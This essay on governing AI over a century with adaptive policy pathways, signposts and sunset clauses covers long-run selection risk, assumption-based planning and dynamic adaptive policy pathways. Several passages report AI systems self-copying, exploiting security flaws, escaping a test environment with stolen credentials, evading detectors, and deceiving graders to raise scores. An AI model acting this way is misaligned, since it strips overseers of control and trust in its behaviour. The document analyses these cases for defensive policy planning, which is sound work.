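# Adaptive policy pathways for governing AI over a century: signposts, trigger points and sunset clauses

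## Long-run selection and the case for committing in stages

Adaptive policy pathways help planners prepare for decades that nobody can forecast. Planners take a few modest measures now, agree on which indicators to watch, and write down beforehand which readings will make them tighten, loosen or replace those measures. Flood authorities in Britain and the Netherlands plan this way because the sea may rise slowly or fast and a new barrier takes many years to build. A century-long plan for artificial intelligence (AI) would need at least one addition, a sunset clause, under which a rule lapses on a set date unless someone renews it. Without one, rules written for the systems of the 2020s could easily stay in force after the reasons for them have gone.

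Most rules for AI concern harm that a particular system might do soon. Long-run selection risk is instead the risk that competition over decades or longer spreads traits and values that almost nobody would have chosen. AI systems compete for users, firms for customers and states for power, and whatever spreads fastest may end up everywhere.

### How selection works

Natural selection can act on things that aren't alive. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to a few conditions, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) restates them in terms that fit software as well as animals. The members of a population must differ (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (retention, which biologists call inheritance), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). Copying doesn't have to be exact. A firm that imitates a rival's product,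 or an engineer who reuses last year's training data, creates enough resemblance.

Suppose a hundred delivery firms plan their routes with the same software, and in ninety-nine of them a human dispatcher confirms every change the software makes. The other firm has dropped its dispatcher and delivers slightly more cheaply. Firms open and close, and new managers copy the settings of rivals that seem to be doing well. If the ratio of firms without a dispatcher to firms with one starts at 1 to 99 and rises by half every year, about 7% of firms will have no dispatcher after five years, 37% after ten and 82% after fifteen. No manager wanted an industry without dispatchers, and most of them may think it a bad idea, but each made only a small decision about their own firm's costs.

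A condition that makes some variants spread faster than others, like the pressure on costs in this industry, is a selection pressure. Its strength shows in the growth advantage, written s, the yearly rate at which the odds of a variant's share rise against its rivals. If the variant holds a share p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and after t years

odds(t) = odds(0) × e^(st).

For the delivery firms e^s is 1.5, so s is about 0.41. Much smaller advantages have the same result, only later. If the ratio rose by 5% a year, the share of firms with no dispatcher would grow from 1% to about 1.3% in five years, a change no survey would pick up, but it would reach half after 94 years.

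AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could go through the same process directly. Hendrycks imagines companies that give their agents stricter or looser side-constraints. Some tell the agent not to break the law, while others tell it only not to get caught. The looser agent has more options, so it sometimes does better, and customers and rivals then adopt its approach. Firms are under selection too. A company whose system has run for a year without needing a correction starts to see its human checks as a cost, and a competitor that has already removed them can charge less. States have faced this pressure for longer, and it is often military. A government that refuses a useful weapon or a more productive economy may lose ground to one that accepts it.

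None of this is harmful in itself. Hendrycks's example of selection outside biology is the web browser. Users left Internet Explorer for Chrome because Chrome worked better, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome. In that case, what spread was more or less what people wanted, and the worry concerns cases where the two differ.

### The main statements of the worry

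Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out an early version of this argument, applied to space colonisation, a setting far from any present policy. In his model, colonists land at a star, grow, and send out "seeds" to further stars, where the first to arrive keeps the place. Let G be the expected number of a colony's seeds that survive to found another colony. If frontier colonies had a G above 1, some could leave a little sooner or fly a little further, accept a smaller G, and still not die out. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the frontier. The race can therefore settle only where G equals 1, with every resource beyond bare replacement going into speed. In Hanson's notation, frontier colonists maximise x/T, the distance covered per generation divided by the generation's length, subject to G ≥ 1.

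Hanson concludes that frontier colonists will come to "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge", regardless of what the first colonists valued. The result assumes that the colonists' values vary or mutate, colonies act independently, nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, and the process runs long enough. Hanson grants that other assumptions are reasonable and leaves coordination among colonies to later work. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) takes up coordination and makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era". So even in the starkest model, people can still change the result for a period.

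In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which, because of competition, "the world develops in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". The historical model is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from an acre than foragers did, so they were more numerous and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, moved away or died, even though early farmers were worse fed and sicker than foragers. Nobody chose this outcome for humanity, and Stone Age technology gave nobody the means to do so.

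Assadi sees two routes to a modern equivalent. Competition might settle into a stable state that no later technology upsets. Or it might change what the competitors value, so that even if people later stopped the race and chose deliberately, they would choose according to the changed values. The second route is the one relevant to AI. Minds that run on computers would be easy to copy and modify, and under uncontrolled competition they might become ever more devoted to their work and lose whatever did not help with it. In the extreme case, which Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they might lose conscious experience because it gave them no competitive advantage.

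Three things could prevent this, according to Assadi: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a defensive advantage so large that a community can ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least the product

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

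Assadi gives no figures, but if each factor is 0.7, the product is about 0.34. Getting it below 1% requires giving each escape about an 80% chance of working even after the earlier ones have failed (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). That seems like a lot of confidence to have in world government. The bound also assumes that selection matters wherever nothing blocks it. Selection might be too slow or too weak even then, in which case the bound does not hold.

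The modern world offers some evidence for that. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, at a cost to their economies, and old constitutions and religions last for reasons that have little to do with competitive advantage. Assadi concedes this and has two answers. People today live far above subsistence, so they can afford choices that make them poorer, but that may not last. Technology also changes so fast that no practice has time to displace the others before conditions shift. If change slows, selection will have time to work.

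Hendrycks does not discuss the second answer but in effect disagrees with it. Selection depends on the number of generations, and AI generations could be so short that "millions or billions" of them might pass within one human lifetime. If that is right, fast technological change does not protect against selection, because a great deal of it can happen between one change and the next. Assadi leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be good or bad, while Hendrycks expects the most influential AI agents to be selfish, in the sense that they spread at others' expense without necessarily intending to. Some philosophers reject that step, for example in *The Selfish Machine*. Whoever is right about selfishness, Assadi's and Hendrycks's accounts imply very different speeds of selection.

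### Why a century defeats forecasting

Recent forecasts about AI have been poor even over short periods. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, recall the mathematician Terence Tao's prediction that AI would be unable to solve the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard test, for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25% of them, up from 2% for earlier models. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, reports that the OECD drew up scenarios for AI through 2030, ranging from a plateau to acceleration, and found too little evidence to rule out any of them, even over a horizon of four years.

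Extending current trends does not help us forecast a century ahead. The computation used to train AI systems has doubled roughly every six months since 2010, according to New America's think-tank paper *Complexity and Global AI Governance*. A century at that pace would be 200 doublings, a roughly 10^60-fold increase. The trend will end, and nobody knows when or what will follow. People also respond to rules, so a forecast that ignores their response is wrong as soon as the rule takes effect. The important actors may not exist yet, either. Assadi imagines someone in the year 600 wondering which state would come to control the Middle East and North Africa. That person would have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

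Hendrycks fairly replies that people predicted eclipses long before they understood gravity, so perhaps we can know which traits competition will favour without knowing how anyone will build the systems. But even if we grant this, the argument gives planners only the direction of change, and they need to know when it will happen.

This condition is called deep uncertainty, in which the parties do not know, or do not agree on, how the system works or how likely its outcomes are. Insurers pricing car accidents know the odds, but governments thinking about AI in 2100 have neither the odds nor an agreed model for computing them.

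### Commit now, wait, or commit in stages

One response is to commit fully now, with strict and permanent limits before the pressures grow. The best argument for it comes from epidemics. Kolt and colleagues point out that border closures do most good early, when the evidence for them is thinnest, and much less once the disease has spread, so the case for strong action can weaken while the evidence improves. But *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that early interventions can lock systems into trajectories that later regulation struggles to correct. Lock-in, where earlier choices leave few or no ways to change course, is a serious danger for selection. Assadi notes that advanced AI systems might hold a set of values unchanged indefinitely, since they need not age and people could reset them if they drifted. This could protect humanity's choice from competition, but it could equally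 make a bad, hurried choice permanent.

Another response is to wait and see. A government that waits has more evidence to go on and avoids rules against dangers that never arrive. But it faces the Collingridge dilemma, in which society may depend on a technology too much to turn back by the time its full risks become a political priority. In the delivery example, the dispatcherless firms are a curiosity at 7%. Seven years later they are the majority, customers are used to their prices, and most of the industry opposes a rule that would bring dispatchers back.

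Xavier, following the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, calls the choice between these two errors the "evidence dilemma". The usual response is to commit in stages. A government adopts modest measures now, watches agreed indicators, and moves to stricter or looser measures when the indicators reach preset values. It spends a little early, mostly on monitoring and keeping its options open, so that it can delay the expensive decisions until it knows more. This is worthwhile only if the knowledge arrives while those decisions can still take effect. Otherwise, a staged plan amounts to wait-and-see with added administrative work.

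The staged approach is older than the debate about AI. Around 1990, researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which had to plan decades ahead while the Cold War was ending. Their method tests a plan by finding the assumptions whose failure would change it. In 2001, Warren Walker and colleagues applied the idea to public policy, proposing policies that specify the conditions for their own revision. Flood planners extended the time horizon. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, from Britain's Environment Agency, set out a sequence of ways to protect London from tidal flooding and used monitored changes to decide when to move from one to the next. Dutch researchers drew similar sequences as branching routes on a map, and in 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel, Walker and Judith ter Maat combined these routes with Walker's adaptive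 policies under the name dynamic adaptive policy pathways.

### What exists for AI

Calls for adaptive rules are common. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) contrasts static rules with dynamic ones that improve as regulators learn, and *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends adaptive regulation as the default for any emerging technology. Neither offers a plan like those of the flood authorities, with named actions and the conditions for moving between them.

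Existing frameworks allow for change but are vague about what should cause it. Kolt and colleagues compared four of them. The American standards agency NIST calls its risk framework a living document, and the European Union can amend certain key provisions of its AI Act without rewriting the whole. None of the four specifies what information would lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues say this is not necessarily a defect, since rules that try to anticipate every contingency tend to fail. That is a fair point, but the openness causes delay, because if nobody has agreed beforehand what evidence counts, the argument about it begins only when the evidence comes in.

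Xavier comes closer to a staged plan. Public bodies would set "if-then" triggers, so that certain capabilities or patterns of incidents automatically bring stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. They would review the arrangement every three or six months. Xavier has not tested the framework, which extends only to 2030 and does not cover selection.

Two essays propose applying the planning methods themselves to AI governance. *Rebooting AI Governance* sketches how simulations of governments, companies and users could test policies against tens of thousands of possible futures. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes a think tank, consultancy or software project that would combine such simulations with adaptive pathways, and its author knows of nobody doing this for AI governance. There seems to be no published pathways plan for AI, and so none that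 addresses long-run selection.

The second of these essays also identifies the difficulty that matters most for selection. A plan of this kind relies on signposts, which are indicators that people monitor because they bear on the plan. Each signpost has a trigger point, the value at which a preset action or review starts. The author warns that where everyone has reason to keep information secret, a signpost may trigger only when it is already time to react.

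Secrecy is one cause of lateness, and speed is another. Suppose regulators can still bring dispatchers back until half of the delivery firms have dropped them, and they set the trigger point at one firm in ten. If the ratio of firms that have dropped dispatchers to firms that still have them rises by half each year, regulators have about five and a half years between the trigger and the halfway mark. If it triples each year, they have two. If their lead time, the time they need to confirm the signal, decide, and put the rule into effect, is three years, the trigger point works at the slower rate and fails at the faster one. Regulators would have to choose the trigger point before they knew which rate they faced. Can they set it early enough for the fast case without imposing costly rules on many industries where the change was never going to happen?

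## Finding the assumptions a plan rests on

The regulators in the delivery example believed they could bring dispatchers back until half the firms had dropped them. If the industry's opposition in fact becomes too strong once a quarter have dropped them, a trigger point at one firm in ten leaves the regulators only 2.7 years to act, even at the slower rate, and they need three. They could measure the share of firms perfectly and still fail because of a belief that nobody had written down and checked. Assumption-based planning is a way of finding such beliefs in time to do something about them.

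### The five steps

RAND developed assumption-based planning for Army 21, the US Army's attempt to plan its doctrine up to thirty years ahead. Until then the Army had extended current trends into one most likely future and planned for that. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) think this is sensible when the most likely future has about an even chance or better of occurring. After the Cold War, no single future was nearly that likely, so they started from the Army's existing plan and looked for what would have to be true for it to make sense.

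The first step is to list the plan's assumptions, meaning any assertions about the future that underlie it, and pick out the important ones. An assumption is important if its failure would force significant changes to the plan. Dewar later called these assumptions load-bearing in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), which is clearer because "important" doesn't have its everyday meaning here. The Army had spent a great deal of money and effort preparing to fight alongside allies, but its operations would stay the same if it fought alone, so the assumption that it would have allies was not load-bearing. The assumption that American long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, since the whole concept depended on it.

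The RAND team read the planning documents, questioned the people who wrote them, and found 23 assumptions. The Army had stated 15 of these and left the other eight unstated. The team prints nine as examples, and of those it considers only the unstated ones arguably load-bearing. Assumptions that nobody argues about can do more damage than the ones people have argued about and written down.

The team also found that the method needs a plan that reflects hard choices. They once tried it on a list of every modernisation the Army would want with unlimited money, and learned very little because the list covered almost any future. The method would yield just as little from many statements of AI principles. A statement that promises safety, innovation and fairness at once involves no trade-offs, so no event could prove it wrong.

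In the second step, planners identify which load-bearing assumptions are vulnerable. They set a time horizon and ask whether any plausible event within it, even an unlikely one, could break the assumption. To stop people from simply projecting current events forward, the RAND team asked sixteen colleagues, almost half of them serving Army officers, to imagine that they had slept for thirty years and had to say what the Army's role now was. They could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world, and their questions showed which changes they thought possible. One was whether the United States was still the world's policeman, which suggested that the assumption that the Army would keep its leading role in global stability might be vulnerable.

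The third step is to define signposts for the vulnerable assumptions. Some are easy to find. For example, weapons tests and sales would show that other countries were learning to defeat American long-range weapons. It is harder to tell whether the United Nations has taken over from the United States as peacekeeper. The team found no single event, such as the UN sending troops to one conflict, that would settle the question.

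The last two steps produce shaping actions and hedging actions. A shaping action is taken now to make an assumption hold, or occasionally to make it fail. A hedging action is taken now to prepare in case an assumption fails. In Dewar's example, you have an important dinner this evening and an unreliable car. Taking the car to the garage is shaping, and asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow theirs is hedging. For the Army's long-range weapons, the main shaping action was to spend enough on research into countermeasures.

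Hedging takes more work, because planners have to suppose the assumption has failed and plan again. In a three-day workshop, one group imagined a world in which the United Nations used regional armies for peacekeeping and the US Army had little to do abroad. They redesigned the Army around a small combat force, a large reserve for domestic assistance, and regular soldiers who trained the reserve. Then they worked back from that design to identify what the Army could do immediately to keep the option open.

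Dewar and colleagues take their best-known business case from Peter Schwartz's book on strategic planning. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the Troll field. The investment depended on gas prices staying where they had been for nearly ten years, and those prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to buy no more than 35% of the market's gas from the Soviet Union. If relations between the Soviet Union and the West improved, cheap Soviet gas could flood the market. Shell's planners wrote a scenario in which the Soviet Union opened up, and listed people who might lead the change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser.

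Shell had no influence over Soviet politics, so it hedged. It worked harder to cut the cost of the platform, and it avoided overinvesting in new oil fields or buying other oil companies at the high prices of the time. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half their price six months earlier. But this success story was told afterwards, and we don't hear about the scenarios that never came true. Dewar and colleagues admit that no short-term result can prove that a planning method works. They judge theirs by whether planners find it useful, which is a weak test, though it's hard to think of a better one that doesn't take decades.

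### Four assumptions behind a century-long AI plan

Suppose a government adopts a staged plan for AI. It registers AI agents that act without supervision, monitors how widely firms use them, and tightens its rules when use reaches preset levels. Every rule lapses unless the legislature renews it.

Over a century, almost every assumption behind this plan is vulnerable, which would make the second step useless. Dewar and colleagues avoid this by limiting how far ahead planners look. If an assumption cannot fail for 25 years and preparing for its failure takes eight, planners can wait 17 years. If it could fail in 20 years and preparing takes 20, they must start today. Planners therefore need to look only as far ahead as the longest preparation that has to begin now, and they can search again for vulnerable assumptions at every review. This works for AI except where a choice made today permanently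 removes an option. Four assumptions seem both load-bearing and vulnerable soon enough to matter.

**People control the copying of AI systems.** Every rule in the plan works through the people who run AI systems, for example by fining a company or ordering it to switch something off. If systems copy themselves onto machines whose owners don't know about them, there is nobody to fine, and the figures behind the trigger points leave out the systems that matter most. A laboratory accident or the deliberate release of a self-copying agent could break this assumption. It could also fail gradually without any escape, if agents routinely start other agents and nobody reviews which of them keep running. People would then still own the machines but no longer decide what gets copied.

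**The plan assumes that developers select for what people want.** It starts with modest measures because most competition between AI systems should then improve them, as it improved web browsers. That assumption fails when the people who choose a system want something that the people affected by it don't. A platform may prefer whichever model keeps users online longest, and a criminal will prefer the one that gets past security filters. Developers may also hand part of the choice to the AI systems. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a case in which people decide which systems get computing power, and so which lines of descent grow. The systems design their own successors, so people can choose only among the successors the systems produce.

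The plan assumes that governments will still be able to reverse course, for example by tightening rules that turn out too loose. Firms that depend on the technology may oppose this, and governments may lose the skills they need. A government that has run its tax office on AI for thirty years could ban the system and find that no one left knows how to do the work. Weak enforcement is a less obvious danger, because it favours AI systems that can evade it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, compares this with bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics.

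That can happen fast. Suppose one in 10,000 illicit agents can hide from a detector that catches nine in ten of the others. Each sweep makes the ratio of agents that can hide to agents that can't ten times larger. If the survivors copy themselves back to their old numbers between sweeps, then after four sweeps half of all illicit agents can hide.

**Early expansion gives no permanent advantage.** While the rules are still modest, some firm or state will pull ahead. A staged plan can tolerate that only if others can catch up. Hanson's space colonists cannot catch up, because whoever reaches a star first keeps it. The best case for optimism is in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, a critic of evolutionary worries about AI. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that decades of competition between computer viruses and antivirus software have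 produced no lasting winner. He grants that early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, but treats this as an exception because humans were uniquely intelligent and the animals much less so. People worry that AI could have the same advantage over us, although Boudry expects well-behaved AI systems to be on our side.

The assumption would fail if being ahead helped the leader grow faster than its rivals. If its continuous growth rate is higher than theirs by 0.1 a year, its size relative to them rises 2.7-fold in ten years and 148-fold in fifty, so it matters how long the advantage lasts. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that most systems set to improve themselves without human help level off quickly. This is somewhat reassuring, but it concerns systems refining themselves and is little evidence about a company that uses its AI to help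 build the next model.

Planners following the RAND method would examine these assumptions one at a time. Four assumptions can fail in 15 combinations, and longer lists soon produce too many to manage, so Dewar and colleagues advise against studying combinations unless one clearly needs it. One combination here does, because if AI systems start copying themselves beyond anyone's control, governments lose much of their power to reverse course at the same time. A plan that relies on reversing course to recover from uncontrolled copying therefore has no backup.

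### Domesticated or evolving?

Biologists and philosophers argued about the first two assumptions throughout 2026. In April, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), that AI systems may soon be able to evolve in the full Darwinian sense. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. They argue that cheating, parasitism and deception reliably appear in ecosystem scenarios, even among very simple programs. For example, Tierra, a simulated world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, produced parasites and then parasites of those parasites.

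Their argument has four steps. First, evolution does not need human-level intelligence. The rabies virus manipulates the animals it infects without any intelligence. Second, AI research is moving towards conditions like those in an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a changed version, and tests whether the new version can do something useful. The agents also get better at writing code, the skill needed to make the next version.

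Third, domestication is a poor guide to what will happen. Farmers selected cattle and maize for traits that did not affect whether farmers could control them, while AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may be what a system needs to escape. Finally, any imperfect control favours the systems that get around it. Müller and colleagues therefore want to "gate replication", so that no AI system reproduces without human permission, and to treat variants of models as genetic material. The Hungarian centre says in its statement that human control over reproduction must be "absolute and complete".

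Boudry's commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, appeared in PNAS in July and condenses his longer essay. He accepts that blind evolution among AI systems would be dangerous, as he and Simon Friederich argued earlier in *The Selfish Machine*, but he denies that it is close. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent gets offspring largely by scoring well on SWE-bench and Polyglot, two sets of coding problems that people chose. He also sees no reason why selecting for ability should produce a wish to escape. Chess programs have been far better than any grandmaster for years and are no harder to control. In his view, a drive for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

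Müller and colleagues had already objected that publicly released models have no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify them, and selection by users, hobbyists and competitors looks more like ecology than animal breeding. Boudry replies that dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, who produced many different breeds. Several breeders with different tastes may even make it less likely that one dangerous type takes over. That seems right where tastes differ. But the delivery firms all wanted lower costs, and many breeders selecting for the same thing have the same effect as a single breeder.

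In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that testers of complex systems can judge only outward behaviour, so they will miss rare, catastrophic failures. If a system fails once in a million runs, 10,000 test runs have about a 1% chance of showing the fault. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders managed well enough without knowing anything about genes. The comparison has a weak point, because a dangerous dog is only one animal, whereas a fault in an AI model is present in every copy.

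They also disagree about deception. Boudry thinks that a language model which appears to deceive is continuing a story of the kind people write. Deceptive markings help a moth spread the genes for them, but in his view a deployed model gains nothing by fooling people, because its future copies do not depend on it. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests otherwise. It treats whole trained models as the units of selection, which developers copy, fine-tune, distil into successors or abandon, largely according to benchmark scores. If a model can raise its score by deceiving the people who grade it, deception does affect how many descendants it has, even though the people doing the selecting did not want that result.

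The most direct evidence on the first assumption comes from two experiments that Müller and colleagues cite. In 2025 researchers reported that AI systems had copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and in 2026 others reported systems copying themselves onto new machines by exploiting security weaknesses. Müller and colleagues agree that neither result came from evolution. Readers commenting on Boudry's second essay raised a further case, from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One reader wrote that the agents had stolen credentials and used a swarm of short-lived sandboxes to evade detection, and called this a functional form of self-preservation and replication. Boudry could reasonably say that the agents' aims came from their training, and Müller and colleagues could reasonably say that the developers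 had lost control of the environment meant to contain them.

What evidence would settle the dispute? Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing five properties of a deployed system:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances without a person;
- whether changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist;
- whether it has some way of producing variation, such as rewriting its own instructions;
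- whether anything rewards some variants over others;
- whether it has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud account.

A system with all five could become a lineage, and Boudry's claim that AI is fully domesticated would then be hard to defend. Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to record which prompts, memories and models each version came from. These records would help test the second assumption. If a trait kept spreading across generations although developers selected against it, that would support Müller and colleagues' view of where things are heading, while a decline in the trait would support Boudry's.

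Boudry cites evidence that newer models do better on alignment tests, which measure whether a system behaves as its developers and users intend. But developers select for high scores on those tests, so scores would rise whether models were behaving better or only getting better at the tests. Behaviour in ordinary use, outside any test the developers had trained against, would be better evidence.

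A planner does not have to wait for the answer, because both sides regard the first assumption as vulnerable within a century. Boudry himself finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, through an accident or a malicious release, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides disagree about how soon the assumption could fail and how bad that would be.

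The second assumption could fail even if Boudry is right. He argues that AI systems will not become selfish while people do the selecting, and he compares systems bred to hold users' attention to cigarettes, a harm that comes from human greed. But long-run selection risk includes harms of that kind. The delivery firms lost their dispatchers although no AI system misbehaved, and the loss is the same whether or not the process counts as domestication.

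### Which actions cannot wait

Once planners know which assumptions are vulnerable, they can list what to do about each. For the sample plan, the list might begin like this.

| Assumption | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|
| People control the copying of AI systems | Require every unattended agent to carry a signed identity that regulators can revoke | Fund teams that can find and shut down rogue copies |
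| Developers select for what people want | Publish independent tests of how systems behave in ordinary use | Keep services available that don't depend on the leading systems |
| Governments can reverse course | Buy from several suppliers, on contracts that end | Keep enough trained staff to do essential work without AI |
| Early expansion gives no permanent advantage | Stop any one firm from buying up scarce inputs such as advanced chips | Agree with other states on a joint response to a runaway leader |

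Sometimes the two kinds of action conflict. Dewar and colleagues give the example of meeting a wild animal, where the right shaping action is to stand still and look fierce, but backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack. Similarly, a government that announces how it will live with escaped agents may weaken the effort to prevent escapes.

Doing everything on the list now would be safe but expensive. Dewar and colleagues sort the actions with a warning-time logic tree, in which planners answer at most two yes-or-no questions about each action. The first is whether there will be any warning that the assumption is failing. If there will, the second is whether the warning will come early enough to complete the action. If so, the action can wait for the signpost, and if not, planners should consider starting now. If there will be no warning, the second question is whether they could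 complete the action quickly once the assumption had clearly failed. If so, they can wait for the failure, and if not, they should again consider starting now.

Take the first assumption and the signed identities for agents, which Rana and Singh also recommend. Suppose the scheme takes four years, two to pass the law and two for cloud companies to build the system.

AI systems have already copied themselves in laboratories. That is some warning that one could escape, but warning of an actual escape is much less certain. A malicious release could come without notice, and the copies that survive longest will be the ones that detectors miss.

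Planners cannot safely assume that the warning will be long enough, because nobody knows how quickly AI systems could become dangerous. The two self-copying experiments appeared about a year apart. A government that began work in response to the first would not have its scheme until 2029, and it is hard to be confident that nothing will go wrong before then. Boudry's position implies a longer wait, because he thinks dangerous drives would take millions of generations of blind selection to develop. The length of that wait depends on how long a generation lasts. A million generations would take 114 years if agents copied themselves once an hour, but less than two years if they did so once a minute. Müller and colleagues expect fewer generations to suffice, because AI systems can pass on what they have learned and redesign themselves on purpose.

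If there is no warning, the government could not introduce the scheme quickly afterwards. It might pass an emergency law within weeks, but it could not attach identities to copies already running on machines that nobody has checked, and each incomplete purge would leave behind the copies that are hardest to find. Work on the identity scheme should therefore start now, whether or not there will be a warning.

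The tree leads to a different answer for a harsher measure, an order to cloud companies to suspend every unattended agent. The order would disrupt many businesses, and if the law already allowed it, the companies could carry it out in days. The government can therefore wait for a clear signal before giving the order, but it must pass the law beforehand. Dewar and colleagues make the same distinction with a picnic that rain might spoil. You clear a space indoors beforehand, and you carry in the table and chairs when the rain starts.

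## Mapping the staged commitments

The warning-time tree deals with one action at a time. It does not help planners decide what should follow the signed identities if they are not enough, or whether one measure taken now would rule out another later. For that, planners need to compare possible sequences of actions, which they can do with dynamic adaptive policy pathways.

The method joins Walker's adaptive policies to the Dutch route maps, and Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, explain what each of them lacked. Walker's policies had signposts, trigger points and prepared responses, but no clear way to put actions in order. The maps showed the order but gave no guidance on turning a map into a plan. The combined method had ten steps, which Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways*, condensed to seven:

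1. Describe the system, decide what counts as success, and list the main uncertainties.
2. Find out when and why the present policy would stop succeeding.
3. List other possible actions and find out the same about each of them.
4. Join the actions into pathways, and compare the pathways on cost, side effects and the options they leave open.
5. Choose the first actions, and settle what to prepare and what to monitor.
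6. Carry out the first actions.
7. Monitor, and change course when a signpost reaches its trigger point.

### Conditions first, dates second

Steps two and three are a search for tipping points. In this method, a tipping point is the condition beyond which an action no longer meets the plan's objective, which can happen without a collapse. A dike designed for one metre of sea-level rise reaches its tipping point at one metre, even if the sea is calm and the dike is in perfect repair.

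Planners identify this condition first, then ask when it might occur. The approach began in the Netherlands after the national weather institute published new climate scenarios in 2006, and officials had to change regulations and update strategic plans based on the old ones. The government wanted plans that depended less on any particular set of scenarios. A dike that can cope with one metre of sea level rise can do so whether the sea reaches that level in 2070 or 2150, so a new forecast changes only the dates on the map.

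This also helps under deep uncertainty, because people who cannot agree on a date can sometimes agree on a condition. Engineers can test a dike without knowing what 2100 will be like. Planners need only a rough date to know which decisions are urgent. Haasnoot and colleagues give the example of a tipping point that planners expect within about 50 years, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

All of this depends on the condition being easier to know than the date, which is true for dikes but much less clear for AI.

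### The Waas River

Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel demonstrate the seven steps on the Waas, an invented river modelled on a stretch of the Rhine delta. Ships carry goods along it from inland to a port, but in dry spells the water gets too low for them. Over the previous 25 years this happened on an average of 29 days a year, about 8% of the time. The objective is to reduce this to under 2%, or roughly seven days a year, and a policy fails if it misses that target four years in a row.

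The main uncertainty is the climate. The researchers take three scenarios, with no climate change, moderate change, and strong change with much drier summers, and generate ten hundred-year weather records for each. This gives 30 possible futures from 2000 to 2100. They run the present policy, which relies on ships of 6,000 tonnes, through a fast, simplified model of the river. The policy fails in 2003 under all three scenarios, so it has to change at once. They then test four alternatives in the same way.

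| Action | Cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Small ships (300 tonnes) | €40 million | After 2100 in every future |
| Medium ships (3,000 tonnes) | €40 million | 2004 |
| Small-scale dredging | €15,000–20,000 a year | 2077 at the earliest; typically 2082 under strong climate change and after 2100 otherwise |
| Large-scale dredging | €180,000–220,000 a year | After 2100 in every future |

The recommended plan begins with small-scale dredging, the only action whose success depends on the climate. Either small ships or large-scale dredging would be safe as a single choice, since both meet the target in all 30 futures.

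The reason is mostly the consequences of a wrong choice. If strong climate change arrives, small-scale dredging still lasts into the 2070s, at a total cost by then of about €1.5 million. Replacing the fleet costs €40 million at the start and commits everyone to ships they may not need. Large-scale dredging does the most environmental harm of the four actions, and in most futures that harm is unnecessary. Small-scale dredging also keeps the alternatives available. In an earlier study of the same river, *Exploring pathways for sustainable water management in river deltas*, Haasnoot, Middelkoop and colleagues (2012) found that planners could later move from it to any of the other three actions without extra cost.

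Combining medium ships with small-scale dredging meets the target until the end of the century, even under strong climate change. Planners who judged each action only by itself would have missed this good option, because medium ships look useless in the table.

The researchers draw this like a metro map. Each action is a coloured line running from left to right through time, and the line stops where the action reaches its tipping point. Circles mark the places where planners can change to another line, and planners can only move forward in time. A pathway is any route that reaches 2100 with the target met, and a scorecard beside the map compares the routes by cost, benefit and side effects.

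Step five turns a route into a plan. For the Waas, this means dredging now, recording how often the water runs low, and finding places to put the dredged soil. Later, if the tipping point seems to be approaching, the government would make shipping companies replace ageing ships with smaller ones. If replacing the fleet took ten years and the tipping point came in 2077, the decision node, meaning the latest workable time to start, would be 2067.

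### A sample plan for self-copying agents

A government drawing such a map for AI might start from the first vulnerable assumption, that people control the copying of AI systems. Its objective would be for people to keep deciding which AI agents get copied. The plan below is illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

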